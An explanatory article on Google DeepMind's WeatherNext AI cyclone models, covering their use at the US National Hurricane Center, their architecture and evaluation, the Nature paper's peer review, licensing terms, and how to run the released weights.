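# How forecasters and researchers have used Google DeepMind's WeatherNext model since its open release in August 2026

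## The August 2026 release and what came before it

WeatherNext is a family of AI weather models from Google DeepMind and Google Research. Some of them also forecast tropical cyclones, which are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. These storms have killed more than 700,000 people over the past 50 years and cost $1.4 trillion, according to Google DeepMind's announcement *WeatherNext* (2026). The company published the code and weights (trained parameters) of its cyclone models with that announcement on 6 August 2026, so anyone with suitable hardware can now run them.

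Google computes forecasts on its own machines, and since June 2025 it has shared them on a public website and with the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. The open release came more than a year later, though press coverage often treats the two as one event.

### From observations to an official forecast

A forecast begins with observations from satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. Crews fly extra missions around dangerous storms to collect more observations. Reinhart describes in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* how the storms Humberto and Imelda came close enough in September 2025 that each might change the other's path. A research jet circled both on the same flight, which nobody had tried before, to collect more data for the models. Software merges the observations with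 an earlier short-range forecast to produce the analysis, the best estimate of wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at every point of a grid.

A physics-based model takes the analysis and solves the equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere, step by step, usually on a supercomputer. An AI model also starts from an analysis, but it forecasts using relationships between pressure, wind, temperature and other variables that it learned from decades of past weather. Training it takes a lot of computing, but each forecast afterwards is quick. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett adds that the two kinds of model make different types of error, so a forecaster gains from having both.

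No analysis of the current weather is exact, and its small errors grow as the forecast runs. Forecasters therefore want an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same situation whose differences show the uncertainty. Google's system produced 50-member ensembles in 2025 and produces 1,000-member ensembles in 2026. The larger size matters most for rare outcomes. If an outcome has a true chance of one in a hundred, and the members are independent and well calibrated, about 60% of 50-member ensembles will not include it, while a 1,000-member ensemble will include it about ten times on average.

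At NHC, all this goes to a human forecaster. Every six hours the centre forecasts each active storm's position and maximum sustained wind at eight intervals from 12 to 120 hours ahead. It also forecasts wind radii, which are the distances that winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots reach in each quadrant around the centre of the storm. The latest run of the main US global model finishes too late for the official forecast. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the cycle that starts at 12:00 UTC, when the forecast goes out at 15:00 but the model's 12:00 run finishes only at about 16:00. NHC therefore takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's present position and strength. NHC also processes Google's forecast and labels the processed version GDMI in its charts.

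Forecasters can also consult blends of several models. One of them, HCCA, weights its component models by past performance and corrects for their known biases. Forecasters still use their own judgement to make the official forecast, taking all of this guidance into account. When interviewers ask Hogsett whether AI will replace them, the answer is "a resounding 'no'". After the storm, NHC specialists review the data and produce the best track, a smoothed record of the storm's positions and winds. They score all forecasts against this record, including their own.

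### Why path and strength needed different models

Large air currents steer a cyclone, so a global model with a fairly coarse grid can predict its path well. The cyclone's strength depends on turbulent processes in and around its compact core, which a coarse grid can't resolve, so regional models with a much finer grid predict strength better. According to Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), computing limits make it hard for one physics-based model to predict both well, because the model has to use approximations to produce an operational forecast in time.

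NHC's scores support this. The global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was the best individual model for path in the Atlantic over 2023–25. Cangialosi and colleagues found that it had little or no skill for strength, meaning it did little or no better than a simple formula based on past storms and the storm's recent behaviour. HWRF, a US regional model, was among the best individual models for strength but near the bottom for path.

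The problem persisted in early AI models. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, written for ECMWF, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) credit AI models with remarkable progress in forecasting storms' paths but describe a persistent tendency to underestimate their strength. Google's cyclone model is an attempt to forecast both path and strength in one system. Its developers trained it on global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The model works on a grid of about 28 kilometres, so a hurricane's eye may span only one or two cells. Google DeepMind says that how the model forecasts strength accurately on such a coarse grid is an open research question.

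### What Google released, and on what terms

Google DeepMind released three models on 6 August, the same day it published a paper in *Nature*. The paper reports results from WeatherNext Cyclones, the version that ran live in the 2025 hurricane season. WeatherNext 2 is a later, very similar version that Google has run since October 2025. WeatherNext 2-mini has a grid spacing of about 111 kilometres and is small enough to run in a free online notebook on a single Google AI chip.

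The two full-size models differ little. *WeatherNext 2*, kashif's documentation of an independent developer's conversion of the weights to another software library, lists the same architecture for both, but WeatherNext 2 also predicts the wind at 100 metres, roughly the hub height of a wind turbine. Each model consists of four separately trained networks, whose forecasts Google combines. *WeatherNext Cyclones*, also by kashif, describes three editions of the cyclone model, with training data that stop at the end of 2022, 2023 or 2024. A fair check of Google's results needs storms that were not in the training data, so a researcher who wants to rerun the 2024 season can use the edition whose data stop at the end of 2023.

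Google licenses the package's code and demonstration notebooks under Apache 2.0, and "all other materials", including the weights, under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 (CC BY 4.0). Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources WeatherNext AI Cyclone Forecasting Model* (2026) incorrectly lists the weights under Apache 2.0 as well. The error matters little for most users, since both licences allow modification and commercial use. But a company that distributes an adapted version of the weights must credit Google and indicate its changes under CC BY 4.0, which, unlike Apache 2.0, grants no patent rights.

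The new licence is a bigger change from Google's own earlier practice. Google DeepMind had published the weights of two earlier weather models, GraphCast and GenCast, under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0) that forbade commercial use and required anyone who shared an adapted version to do so on the same terms. Those conditions still appear in a copy of the documentation from December 2025. They let a private forecasting company study GraphCast's weights but not build a paid service on them, which the new licence allows for WeatherNext 2. According to Google's terms of use, the new licensing also applies to GraphCast and GenCast, now called WeatherNext Graph and WeatherNext Gen. Google's developer page listed the same licences in late November 2026. Google's live forecasts fall under separate conditions.

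### NHC's first season with the forecasts

The partnership with NHC is based on a research agreement between Google and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the centre's parent agency. NOAA says that under the agreement, Google supplies cyclone forecasts in near real time and maintains a website to display them, while NOAA evaluates the models and reports back. The website, Weather Lab, opened to the public on 12 June 2025. It offered more than two years of past forecasts for download as well as live ones, so outsiders could evaluate them independently. A team at the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere, at Colorado State University, had already evaluated some forecasts. Kate Musgrave, a research scientist there, reported "comparable or greater skill than the best operational models" in predicting cyclones' path and strength, and wanted to see the result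 confirmed in a live season.

That season, NHC used AI-based models of this kind in real-time operations for the first time. Hogsett says the models were tested and verified before any operational use, and that forecasters then gained experience with them and began to treat them as guidance alongside the older models. GDMI was missing for the first two Atlantic storms of the year and the first five in the eastern Pacific. By the end of November, NHC had referred to Google's model in many of its forecast discussions, the short texts in which forecasters explain their reasoning, according to the Florida public radio station WUSF (2025).

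Hurricane Melissa established the model's reputation. When NHC issued its first advisory, on 21 October 2025, the steering currents were weak, the models disagreed widely about the path, and it was unclear how fast the storm would develop. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a tropical storm with 40-knot winds, NHC forecast that it would strengthen rapidly and cross western Jamaica as a Category 4 hurricane, on a scale that ends at 5. NHC's four-day forecast of the landfall position was off by only 11 nautical miles (about 20 kilometres). According to *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025), NHC gave almost three days' notice that Melissa would make landfall at Category 5. NHC had never before forecast that strength for a hurricane that was still at Category 1. Melissa came ashore at New Hope, Jamaica, on 28 October with winds of 160 knots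 (about 185 miles per hour), which ties the Atlantic record for a landfall. Preliminary figures give 93 deaths across the Caribbean, 45 of them in Jamaica.

Google DeepMind writes that its model helped NHC forecast Melissa by predicting both the rapid strengthening and the landfall in Jamaica. NHC's accounts support much of this claim. Hogsett recalls that the AI models "honed in very early on the likely track and intensity", and Reinhart ranks GDMI as the top model for Melissa's path, as accurate as the official forecast or slightly better. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) adds that the model gave forecasters extra confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts.

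The official forecasts of strength, though, had smaller errors than every model out to 96 hours, so the forecasters improved on their guidance, including Google's. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the confidence for bolder strength forecasts to better regional hurricane models as well as the new AI ensembles. Google's model was one good source among several, and probably an important one, but nobody can rerun that week without it to measure how much it helped.

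KION, a Californian broadcaster, reported that Hogsett and a Google DeepMind representative both warned against judging the model by a single hurricane. Hogsett has also pointed out that the traditional models did better in other cases.

### Five stages of use

"NHC uses Google's model" can mean several things, and so can the same sentence about any other agency or research group. It helps to separate five:

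- Consulted: someone has looked at the forecasts, for instance on Weather Lab.
- Tested: someone has scored them against what the storms went on to do.
- Routinely displayed: the forecasts reach forecasters' screens as a matter of course, next to those of other models.
- Weighed in official forecasts: forecasters take them into account when they write the forecast that the public receives.
- Run locally: someone outside Google has downloaded the released weights and computed forecasts from them.

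By the end of 2025, the National Hurricane Center had tested Google's forecasts and displayed them in an experimental version of its workstation software during Tropical Storm Gabrielle, and its forecasters had cited them in their discussions. None of this required the model's weights, which were not yet public, so it was not an effect of the August 2026 release. Similarly, a forecaster who received Google's live forecasts in July 2026 and still received them in September has not necessarily adopted the open model.

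A student who runs WeatherNext 2-mini on one old hurricane has reached the fifth stage, while an agency that consults GDMI when issuing warnings may never need to, so the fifth stage is not necessarily the most advanced. Partnerships are even weaker evidence of use. In June 2025 Google DeepMind named the UK Met Office, the University of Tokyo and the Japanese company Weathernews among those working with it to improve its models. This shows collaboration, but not whether any of them gave the forecasts to a duty forecaster.

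### Timeline to December 2026

- 12 June 2025: Weather Lab opens. NHC forecasters are by now seeing Google's live cyclone forecasts.
- October 2025: WeatherNext 2 goes into operation at Google.
- 28 October 2025: Melissa strikes Jamaica.
- 17 November 2025: Google presents WeatherNext 2 to the public, the occasion for The Tech Outlook's *Google DeepMind and Google Research officially introduce the WeatherNext 2 model* (2025).
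- 30 March 2026: NHC publishes its full scores for the 2025 season.
- 6 August 2026: the *Nature* paper appears, and Google DeepMind releases code and weights.
- 3 September 2026: the successor model arrives with Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026).
- 10 September 2026: Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that Google's forecasts lead the season's path scores so far.
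- 13 November 2026: Google opens two datasets, one for mapping precipitation and one of satellite images, with Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: the Atlantic hurricane season ends.

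## How the model forecasts a cyclone and what its authors showed

WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. At each step it also estimates where tropical cyclones are, how strong they are and how far their winds extend. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) described a version that forecast only the weather. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, added the cyclone forecasts. *Nature* also published the referees' reports and the authors' replies as a *Peer Review File*, which is useful for learning what the authors chose not to test.

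### One forecast, step by step

The model starts from two ECMWF analyses, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, so its input shows how the weather is changing. Each covers the globe on a quarter-degree grid of just over a million points. At every point the model takes in temperature, humidity, wind and the height of the pressure surface at 13 atmospheric levels, plus five surface quantities such as sea-level pressure and sea surface temperature.

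The first part of the network transfers these data to a mesh of triangles. The mesh covers the sphere almost evenly, whereas the points of a latitude-longitude grid are closer together near the poles. According to kashif's documentation, the mesh has 40,962 nodes and the network has about 184 million parameters. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then processes the data in 24 layers. In each layer, every node combines its own information with that of nodes up to 32 links away, a distance of a few thousand kilometres. The last part of the network transfers the result back to the grid.

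The model outputs the global weather six hours later, plus 16 maps that describe cyclones. One map shows how likely it is that a cyclone's centre lies near each point. The other 15 show the properties a cyclone would have if its centre were at each point. These are its maximum wind, its central pressure, the radius at which its wind is strongest, and twelve wind radii (three wind speeds in four quadrants).

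The model then drops the older of its two input states, adds its own forecast as the newer one, and repeats the step. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast. The cyclone maps don't go back into the model, so a storm's forecast strength at one step has no direct effect on the next. One referee worried that the forecast strength might therefore jump from step to step. The authors answered in the *Peer Review File* that such jumps would have produced many false alarms for rapid strengthening, and that they had not found many false alarms.

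A separate program, the tracker, turns the maps into storm tracks. It starts from the storm's observed position, looks for a nearby peak in the next map of likely centres, and interpolates the storm's wind, pressure and size at that peak. Google replaced the tracker on 25 September 2025, before Melissa formed. The old one averaged values around the centre, which blurred the wind radii. When Alet and colleagues reran the season with the same network and the new tracker, the strength forecasts improved noticeably and the wind radii improved greatly. So for most of that summer NHC received worse forecasts of storm size than the network could have produced.

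### Random numbers and four networks

To make different ensemble members, the model draws 32 random numbers at each step and feeds them into the layers that rescale the signals inside the network. Without them, the network would give the same forecast every time it ran on the same input. Each draw in effect creates a slightly different network. The same 32 numbers act at every point on the globe, so the weather over Cuba can't vary independently of the weather over Florida. A single step produces about 87 million values, and all the randomness in them comes from those 32 numbers.

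In training, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, of a quantity whose true value y is on record. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first part penalises distance from the truth and the second rewards disagreement between the forecasts. If the truth lies between the two forecasts, the loss is zero. Otherwise it equals the distance from the truth to the nearer forecast. For a storm that reached 100 knots, forecasts of 90 and 110 give a loss of 0, and forecasts of 80 and 90 give a loss of 10. Spreading the forecasts too widely raises the average loss, because two independent draws will often land on the same side of the truth and far from it. On average, the loss is smallest when the spread of the forecasts matches the real uncertainty.

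This loss scores every location and variable separately, with no direct penalty for a map whose parts don't fit together. A referee asked why the forecasts should be physically coherent at all, and the authors responded by adding tests of regional averages and regional maxima. The model beat GenCast, Google's previous ensemble model, in every comparison of averages and 99% of the comparisons of maxima. In their 2025 preprint, Alet and colleagues speculate that with only 32 numbers to vary, the easiest way for the network to get each location right is to get the relations between locations right too. They also found faint honeycomb patterns in some humidity forecasts, an imprint of the mesh.

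The random numbers represent the unpredictability of the weather. Training the network from a different random start would have produced a somewhat different one, so Google accounts for this uncertainty too by combining four separately trained networks. Each network supplies 12 or 13 members of a 50-member ensemble, and each member uses a single network for all 15 days.

The authors gave little evidence for using exactly four networks. They told a referee that they had informally tried more and seen no significant gain, and they offered no formal comparison with fewer. In the preprint, a single smaller network already beat GenCast on more than 90% of the quantities tested, so the basic method works with one. But a single network can go wrong. One training run produced unstable forecasts, and the authors discarded that network and trained a replacement.

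All ensemble members start from the same two analyses. Physics-based ensembles usually also vary the starting state to reflect uncertainty in the analysis. A referee pointed out that the manuscript seemed to claim the model represented this uncertainty, and the authors corrected the text.

### Training on weather and storms together

Most of the training data describe ordinary weather. Training began with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to early 2018. It finished with ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 onwards, the kind of data the model receives in live use. In this last stage, the network made forecasts of up to eight steps so that it learned to work from its own output.

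The storm data come from IBTrACS, an international archive of best tracks. Some agencies define a storm's maximum wind as an average over one minute and others over ten. The authors used the values from NHC and the US Joint Typhoon Warning Center, which are all one-minute averages. A weather service that works with ten-minute winds can't compare them directly with the model's.

IBTrACS is a table, but the network works with maps, so the authors turned each storm's position into a smooth bump on a map. They filled in its wind, pressure and size only within 120 kilometres of the centre, left the rest of each map blank, and excluded the blank areas from the loss.

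A referee asked why the authors hadn't trained a weather model first and a separate cyclone model afterwards, since the cyclone maps don't feed back into the forecast. The authors replied that the archive holds fewer than 5,000 storms, too few to learn from alone. A network that also trains on terabytes of weather data can learn general patterns from that data and apply them to storms.

Alet and colleagues ran two experiments on the storms of 2023 to measure the benefit. In the first, they compared a network trained on weather and storms with one trained on weather alone. They ignored the cyclone maps and used a conventional tracker, TempestExtremes, to find the storms in both networks' weather forecasts. Joint training slightly improved the path forecasts, but the difference was significant only between about five and seven days ahead. The strength forecasts barely changed. In the second,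 they kept the jointly trained network and compared TempestExtremes with the tracker that uses the cyclone maps. The map-based tracker consistently improved the strength forecasts. It also improved the path forecasts a little in the first days, because it can place a storm's centre between grid points.

The improvement in strength forecasts therefore comes almost entirely from predicting strength directly, rather than from a better forecast of the surrounding weather. Neither experiment tests the referee's alternative, a second network that learns to estimate strength from a finished weather forecast. The authors argue plausibly that such a network would do worse, but they did not train one.

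### What the authors tested, and on which years

Google DeepMind describes the evaluation as covering 2023 and 2024, although one of the charts in its announcement includes 2025. The authors added the 2025 results during peer review and left the editor to decide which years the abstract should name. The years depend on the result:

| Test | Years | Where | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, strength and wind radii | 2023–24 | Worldwide, but only the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific when HAFS is included | ECMWF's ensemble, GenCast, HAFS |
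| Further physics-based models | 2023–24 | North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | Five global and regional models, including HWRF |
| General weather | 2023 | Worldwide | ECMWF's ensemble, GenCast |
| The 2025 season | 2025 | North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | Old, new and live versions of the tracker |

HAFS is the newer US regional hurricane model, with a 2-kilometre grid around the storm. It runs only in the two basins that NHC covers, and the authors counted a forecast only if every model in the comparison had made one. Their 2025 results leave out the rest of the world because the storm records there were not yet final.

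For each test year in 2023–24, the authors used the version of the model trained only on earlier years. They also made some choices that favoured its rivals. They scored ECMWF's ensemble as if it reached forecasters after six hours, though it usually takes about 12. GenCast's raw winds are much too weak, so the authors estimated its storms' strength from central pressure, which reduced the error.

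WeatherNext Cyclones had smaller average errors in forecasting a cyclone's path than every physics-based model at all lead times up to five days. Its strength forecasts were better at almost all of those lead times. It also forecast wind radii better than these models. According to Google DeepMind's charts, its average error three days ahead was about 100 kilometres for path and about 11 knots for strength. The comparison with regional models used 718 forecasts at one day, 390 at three days and 216 at five.

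Forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors, so 390 forecasts provide fewer than 390 independent tests. The authors allowed for this by resampling whole storms 1,000 times to check whether a difference was significant.

In the comparison of strength forecasts, HAFS is scored on a single forecast, while WeatherNext Cyclones is scored on the average of its ensemble, and averaging cancels some of the random error. A referee called this unfair. The authors acknowledged the advantage but replied that forecasters routinely use ensemble averages and that NHC scores them alongside single forecasts. That is a good answer for a forecaster who wants the best guidance, but part of the gap still comes from using an ensemble, and HAFS needs too much computing power to run as one. HAFS also had the smaller error in a fair number of individual cases.

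The authors also tested the model's probabilities. For rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, the model often gave fewer false alarms than the leading operational models while catching the same share of events. They also measured the value of a larger ensemble to someone deciding whether to prepare. If preparing costs a thousandth of the damage it would prevent, it pays to prepare whenever the chance of damage exceeds 0.1%, but a 50-member ensemble can't show a chance between zero and 2%. For such a user, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead was worth more than a 50-member forecast five days ahead.

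The model forecasts cyclones up to 15 days ahead. Few last more than a week, so the authors scored its forecasts of path and strength only up to seven days and its probabilities up to ten. Their 15-day tests covered general weather, where the model beat ECMWF's ensemble on 99.2% of the quantities and lead times compared, by 10.8% on average.

Four of the paper's authors work at NHC, which makes the tests more likely to match what forecasters need but also means the paper is not an outside evaluation.

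### The extra day and the decade

Google DeepMind says that the model gives forecasters an extra day of accuracy. The authors measured this by comparing how far ahead each model could forecast before its average error reached a fixed size. WeatherNext Cyclones forecast a cyclone's path 27 hours further ahead than ECMWF's ensemble in 2023–24 before its average error reached 300 kilometres. It forecast strength 40 hours further ahead than HWRF before its average error reached 15 knots.

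The "decade of progress" comes from applying the same method to the older models' history. Between 2005–14 and 2015–24, ECMWF's ensemble gained about 22 hours at the 300-kilometre mark. Between 2009–14 and 2019–24, HWRF gained about 31 hours at 15 knots. The AI model's lead is larger than the ten-year gain in both cases. The path figure agrees with a rule of thumb that Ferran Alet, one of the paper's lead authors, gave in an interview with Hunt (2026) in *Ask a Scientist*, which puts the historical gain at about one day of accuracy per decade.

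The arithmetic is correct, but the strength figure makes the model look somewhat better than it should, because it comes from a comparison with HWRF, which newer models have since replaced. Alet and colleagues chose HWRF because it has the longest record of any regional model. The decade also can't be credited to AI alone, because WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on ECMWF's analyses, which rely on physics-based models, and starts every forecast from them. As they point out, it therefore benefits from the progress made in those analyses.

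An extra day of accuracy on average doesn't necessarily mean an extra day of warning for a particular storm, although Alet tells Hunt that Jamaica had an additional day to prepare for Melissa.

### What the referees objected to

The referees were mostly enthusiastic. One had already tested Google's live forecasts and reported that they predicted cyclone strength and rapid intensification better than existing models. This is some of the best support in the *Peer Review File* because it doesn't depend on the authors' own tests.

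Three referees raised concerns about the code, while a fourth was satisfied. The first submission contained extracts, and one referee wrote that they were not enough to understand the model's architecture and training. Another could not run them. A third feared that the code would stay with DeepMind and NHC, putting forecasting centres elsewhere at a disadvantage. The authors supplied the tracker and the code that prepares the storm data. They said they were still rewriting the network code for release, and promised to provide the weights, the full code for running the model and a minimal training pipeline once the paper was accepted.

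In the second round of review, one referee ran the demonstration notebook without trouble but noted that the architecture and weights were still missing. The referees therefore recommended the paper without running the complete model on their own machines, although they could query a version on Google's servers. The August release included most of what had been promised, but Google's developer page doesn't mention a training pipeline.

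The authors did not run every further test requested of them. A referee asked how well the model predicts the formation of new storms. The authors declined to score this separately because the exact time and place of formation are among the noisiest entries in the records, and they argued that their probability tests cover it indirectly. They gave a similar answer to a request for hit rates, which would show whether the model forecasts only the easy storms. They also did not test any alternative to the 120-kilometre radius used in training, because each one would require expensive retraining.

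The referee who praised the live forecasts also worried that the paper made cyclone forecasting look like a solved problem, at a time of cuts to public weather research. The authors toned down some wording and added limitations. When asked again to address research that doesn't use AI, they said they could not make firm statements about its future without stronger justification.

### The puzzle of the coarse grid

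Before this model, most specialists assumed that forecasting a storm's strength well required a very fine grid. Google DeepMind says the model's grid is 100 times coarser than that of traditional models, which is roughly right if one compares the area of the grid cells. The spacing between grid points is about 14 times that of HAFS.

Part of the explanation is that WeatherNext Cyclones learned from the best tracks which wind speeds went with which weather patterns, so it doesn't read a storm's strength off its own wind map. On a 28-kilometre grid, the strongest winds blur into the weaker winds around them, so a tracker that looks for the highest value finds one that is too low. This contributes to the underestimates that Maier-Gerber and colleagues describe in other AI models, but it doesn't limit WeatherNext Cyclones' estimate. One referee argued that the model therefore infers a storm's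 strength and does not simulate the storm's core, and the authors changed their wording in response.

That explains why the model lacks the bias, but not why its forecasts are skilful. The network never receives the storm's observed wind speed as an input. It estimates the storm's current and future strength from two coarse maps of the atmosphere, and does so better than models that simulate the core in detail. The authors conclude that the coarse maps must contain enough information to do this, but nobody has yet shown what that information is.

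The model's errors in forecasting a storm's strength tend to be larger for stronger storms, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between error and strength.

Alet and colleagues found that the smaller version of the model, with a 111-kilometre grid and a single network of 16 layers, forecasts a cyclone's path, strength and size less accurately than the full model but still mostly better than earlier models. A hurricane's eye usually fits inside a single cell of that grid, so the small model can't be relying on the shape of the eye or the ring of storms around it.

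## Choosing between Google's live forecasts and running the released model

A weather service can use WeatherNext's cyclone forecasts without running the model. It can view them on Weather Lab, download the storm tracks from the same site, or get gridded weather data from Google's cloud. It can also download the released weights and run the model itself. The table compares these routes as they stood in November 2026.

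| | View Weather Lab | Download its tracks | Take gridded data | Run the released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free for now | Free for now | Free for now | Chips, storage and staff time |
| Delay after the forecast's start time | No published target | No published target | 6 h 50 min for WeatherNext 2 | 5 h 40 min for the analysis, then computing |
| Licence for live forecasts | Google's live-data terms | Google's live-data terms | Google's live-data terms | CC BY 4.0 on the weights |
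| Licence for archived forecasts | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 on the weights |
| Control over the output | None | Own corrections and blends | Own processing of the weather, but no cyclone maps | Start time, ensemble size, edition and tracker |
| If Google stops the service | Access ends | Archived files stay usable | Archived files stay usable | The saved copy still runs |

### What Google's services contain

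Weather Lab maps the tracks from WeatherNext Cyclones beside ECMWF's ensemble and single high-resolution forecasts. Google offers the tracks as CSV, which any spreadsheet can open, or in ATCF, the text format that hurricane centres use. The files give the storm's position and strength in each ensemble member, along with the observed track, and go back to about 2023. They are the obvious place to start for a service whose software already reads ATCF, because it can put Google's forecast next to its other models with little work.

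Gridded data take more effort to get because users have to fill in a request form, which Google usually approves within five to seven business days. Anyone with a Google account can apply, without a paid contract. Google's file store, Cloud Storage, holds every ensemble member. For WeatherNext 3, the database service BigQuery and the mapping service Earth Engine hold only averages and percentiles of the surface weather, so a user can't follow a storm through one member there.

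Google's lists of variables in the gridded data for WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3 don't include the cyclone maps. Anyone who wants to find storms in these data has to use a conventional tracker, which gives worse strength forecasts than the cyclone maps do. The Weather Lab tracks are better for the storm itself, though the gridded data are useful for its surroundings, such as the steering winds.

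Open-Meteo, a weather data provider, also distributes WeatherNext 2's 64-member ensemble, but only from the runs that start at 00:00 and 12:00 UTC. According to Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather*, customers can also do custom runs on Google's cloud, choosing the ensemble size and forecast length. This gives them some of the control of a local run without the hardware, but the terms are stricter. Google forbids customers to use these models or their forecasts to develop "a similar or competing product or service", so a private forecasting company would want legal advice first.

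### How long a forecaster waits

None of these forecasts can start until ECMWF delivers its analysis. ECMWF's schedule (Blanchonnet, 2026) sets delivery of the 00:00 UTC analysis for 05:40. Google aims to deliver WeatherNext 2's forecast from that analysis to Cloud Storage at 06:50 and to BigQuery and Earth Engine at 07:30. Deliveries usually arrive within 15 minutes of the target but are occasionally an hour or more late, in which case Google asks users to email.

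A service that receives the analysis at 05:40 and runs the model itself could therefore gain at most about 70 minutes over Google's delivery. Some services could start earlier because, according to ECMWF's *Minutes matter*, the centre sends products to its member states and some commercial users as soon as it generates them.

The gain would make no difference to NHC, which issues forecasts at 03:00 and 09:00 UTC, among other times. Whoever computes it, the 00:00 run misses the 03:00 forecast and is ready well before the 09:00 one. A service with a different timetable might benefit.

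### What the live-data terms allow

The licence on Google's forecasts depends on the time they describe. Google's live-data terms apply until an hour after that time. The CC BY 4.0 licence then applies, and anyone may republish the data with credit. A forecast issued on Monday for Friday evening seems to stay under the live terms until an hour after the forecast time on Friday. Researchers can therefore score the forecasts freely after a storm, but a service that wants to use them during the storm has to read the live-data terms carefully.

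The June 2025 version of Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* allows a service to use live forecasts internally for any purpose. The service may publish a product derived from them only if nobody could recover Google's data from it without significant effort or expense. Google counts data that has only been recoloured, reformatted or cropped as unmodified. The cut-off was 48 hours in that version. Google has since shortened it to one hour and may have changed other clauses.

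Google's terms for its live forecasts let a forecaster study the tracks and write a bulletin, but the forecaster's weather service may not put the tracks on its own public map. Read literally, the terms also require the bulletin, even if it is a hurricane warning, to state that the data are "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use". The National Hurricane Center has a separate research agreement with Google, so these terms may not apply to it.

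The 2025 text also excludes residents of Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and several countries and regions under sanctions, and forbids use of the live data in those places. This is a serious restriction for typhoon forecasting because Japan's weather agency is the official regional typhoon centre for the western North Pacific.

CC BY 4.0 doesn't exclude any countries. If the exclusion still stands, a Japanese service without a special agreement could run the released model but couldn't use Google's live forecasts from the same model. Google invites anyone who wants to use the data in ways the terms don't permit to get in touch.

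### When Google or ECMWF changes something

Google can charge for live data if it gives at least a month's written notice. It can also change or stop the data at its sole discretion, and promises only to "endeavour" to give reasonable notice.

On 29 July 2026, Google deprecated the WeatherNext Gen and WeatherNext Graph forecasts on BigQuery and Earth Engine and told users to move to newer models, though it still offers the weights of both. The deprecation is a good reason to download the WeatherNext 2 weights now, even for a service with no immediate plan to run them. Google can't revoke a CC BY 4.0 licence from someone who complies with it, so a saved copy stays usable.

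But a saved copy of the model doesn't adapt when its inputs change. ECMWF upgraded its forecasting system on 12 May 2026, which affects the analyses that WeatherNext starts from. According to the July version of Google's *Model deprecation*, WeatherNext 2 could lose some accuracy as a result, and Google had no date for a corrected version. After WeatherNext 3 launched, Google recommended switching to it because it was trained partly on data from the new system.

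Someone who uses the released weights can't run WeatherNext 3, because its weights aren't public. They have to start the older model from the new analyses, and its latest edition was trained on data only through the end of 2024. Weather Lab's tracks may have the same problem, since they also come from WeatherNext Cyclones.

Neither version of the notice says how large the loss is or whether it affects cyclones. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compared live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026, after the upgrade. WeatherNext 2 was still roughly level with ECMWF's own AI ensemble on temperature and slightly better on wind near the ground. The loss was probably not large for everyday weather, but the comparison didn't cover storms, so a service that relies on the released model should check its own storm forecasts from before and after May 2026.

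### A local run from start to finish

To run the model, a user first needs the two ECMWF analyses it starts from. Many research groups already have copies of ERA5, but kashif warns that the model is designed to start from the operational analysis instead. Google provides enough sample data with the weights for a first try.

Next, the user chooses a checkpoint, meaning a saved set of weights. Google's *Release notes* mention only the mini version's weights, but the full-size weights are also public. For a live storm, or any storm since the start of 2025, the natural choice is the checkpoint whose training data end in 2024. For earlier storms, the user needs a checkpoint with an earlier cutoff.

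Users of kashif's conversion on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, can easily test the model on dates it was trained on. The conversion loads the newest edition unless the user asks for another, and its worked example starts on 7 October 2024, which falls within that edition's training data. That is fine for checking that the software works, which is how kashif presents the example. But a user who tries a hurricane from the same month with the same settings is partly testing how well the model reproduces its training data.

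The user then runs each ensemble member with one of the four networks, taking 60 steps for a 15-day forecast. According to kashif, each member needs roughly 50 gigabytes of memory at the full quarter-degree resolution. The weights take up less than one gigabyte of this, and intermediate results take up most of the rest.

Fifty gigabytes is more memory than a typical gaming graphics card has, but a large data-centre card can run one member at a time. Running members one after another gives the same results as running them together, so limited memory slows a large ensemble but doesn't prevent it. If the user fixes the random seed for each member, anyone can reproduce that member later.

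The next step is to run the tracker, which kashif's conversion doesn't include. The user has to either get it from Google's original repository and adapt the model's output to it, or use Google's code throughout. For a live storm, the tracker starts from an observed position issued by a warning centre such as NHC.

Before trusting a local run, the user should reproduce a known case. A single six-hour step is a good first test because mistakes such as wrong units show up immediately. In kashif's example, the typical error in sea-level pressure was 47 pascals, compared with 260 for a forecast that assumed no change in the weather. The user can then forecast a past storm from the same start time as a forecast in Weather Lab's archive and compare the two. Individual members won't match, because the random numbers differ, but the average track and the spread should be close. Archived tracks from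 before 25 September 2025 may come from Google's old tracker, so differences in storm strength and size may not mean that the local run is wrong.

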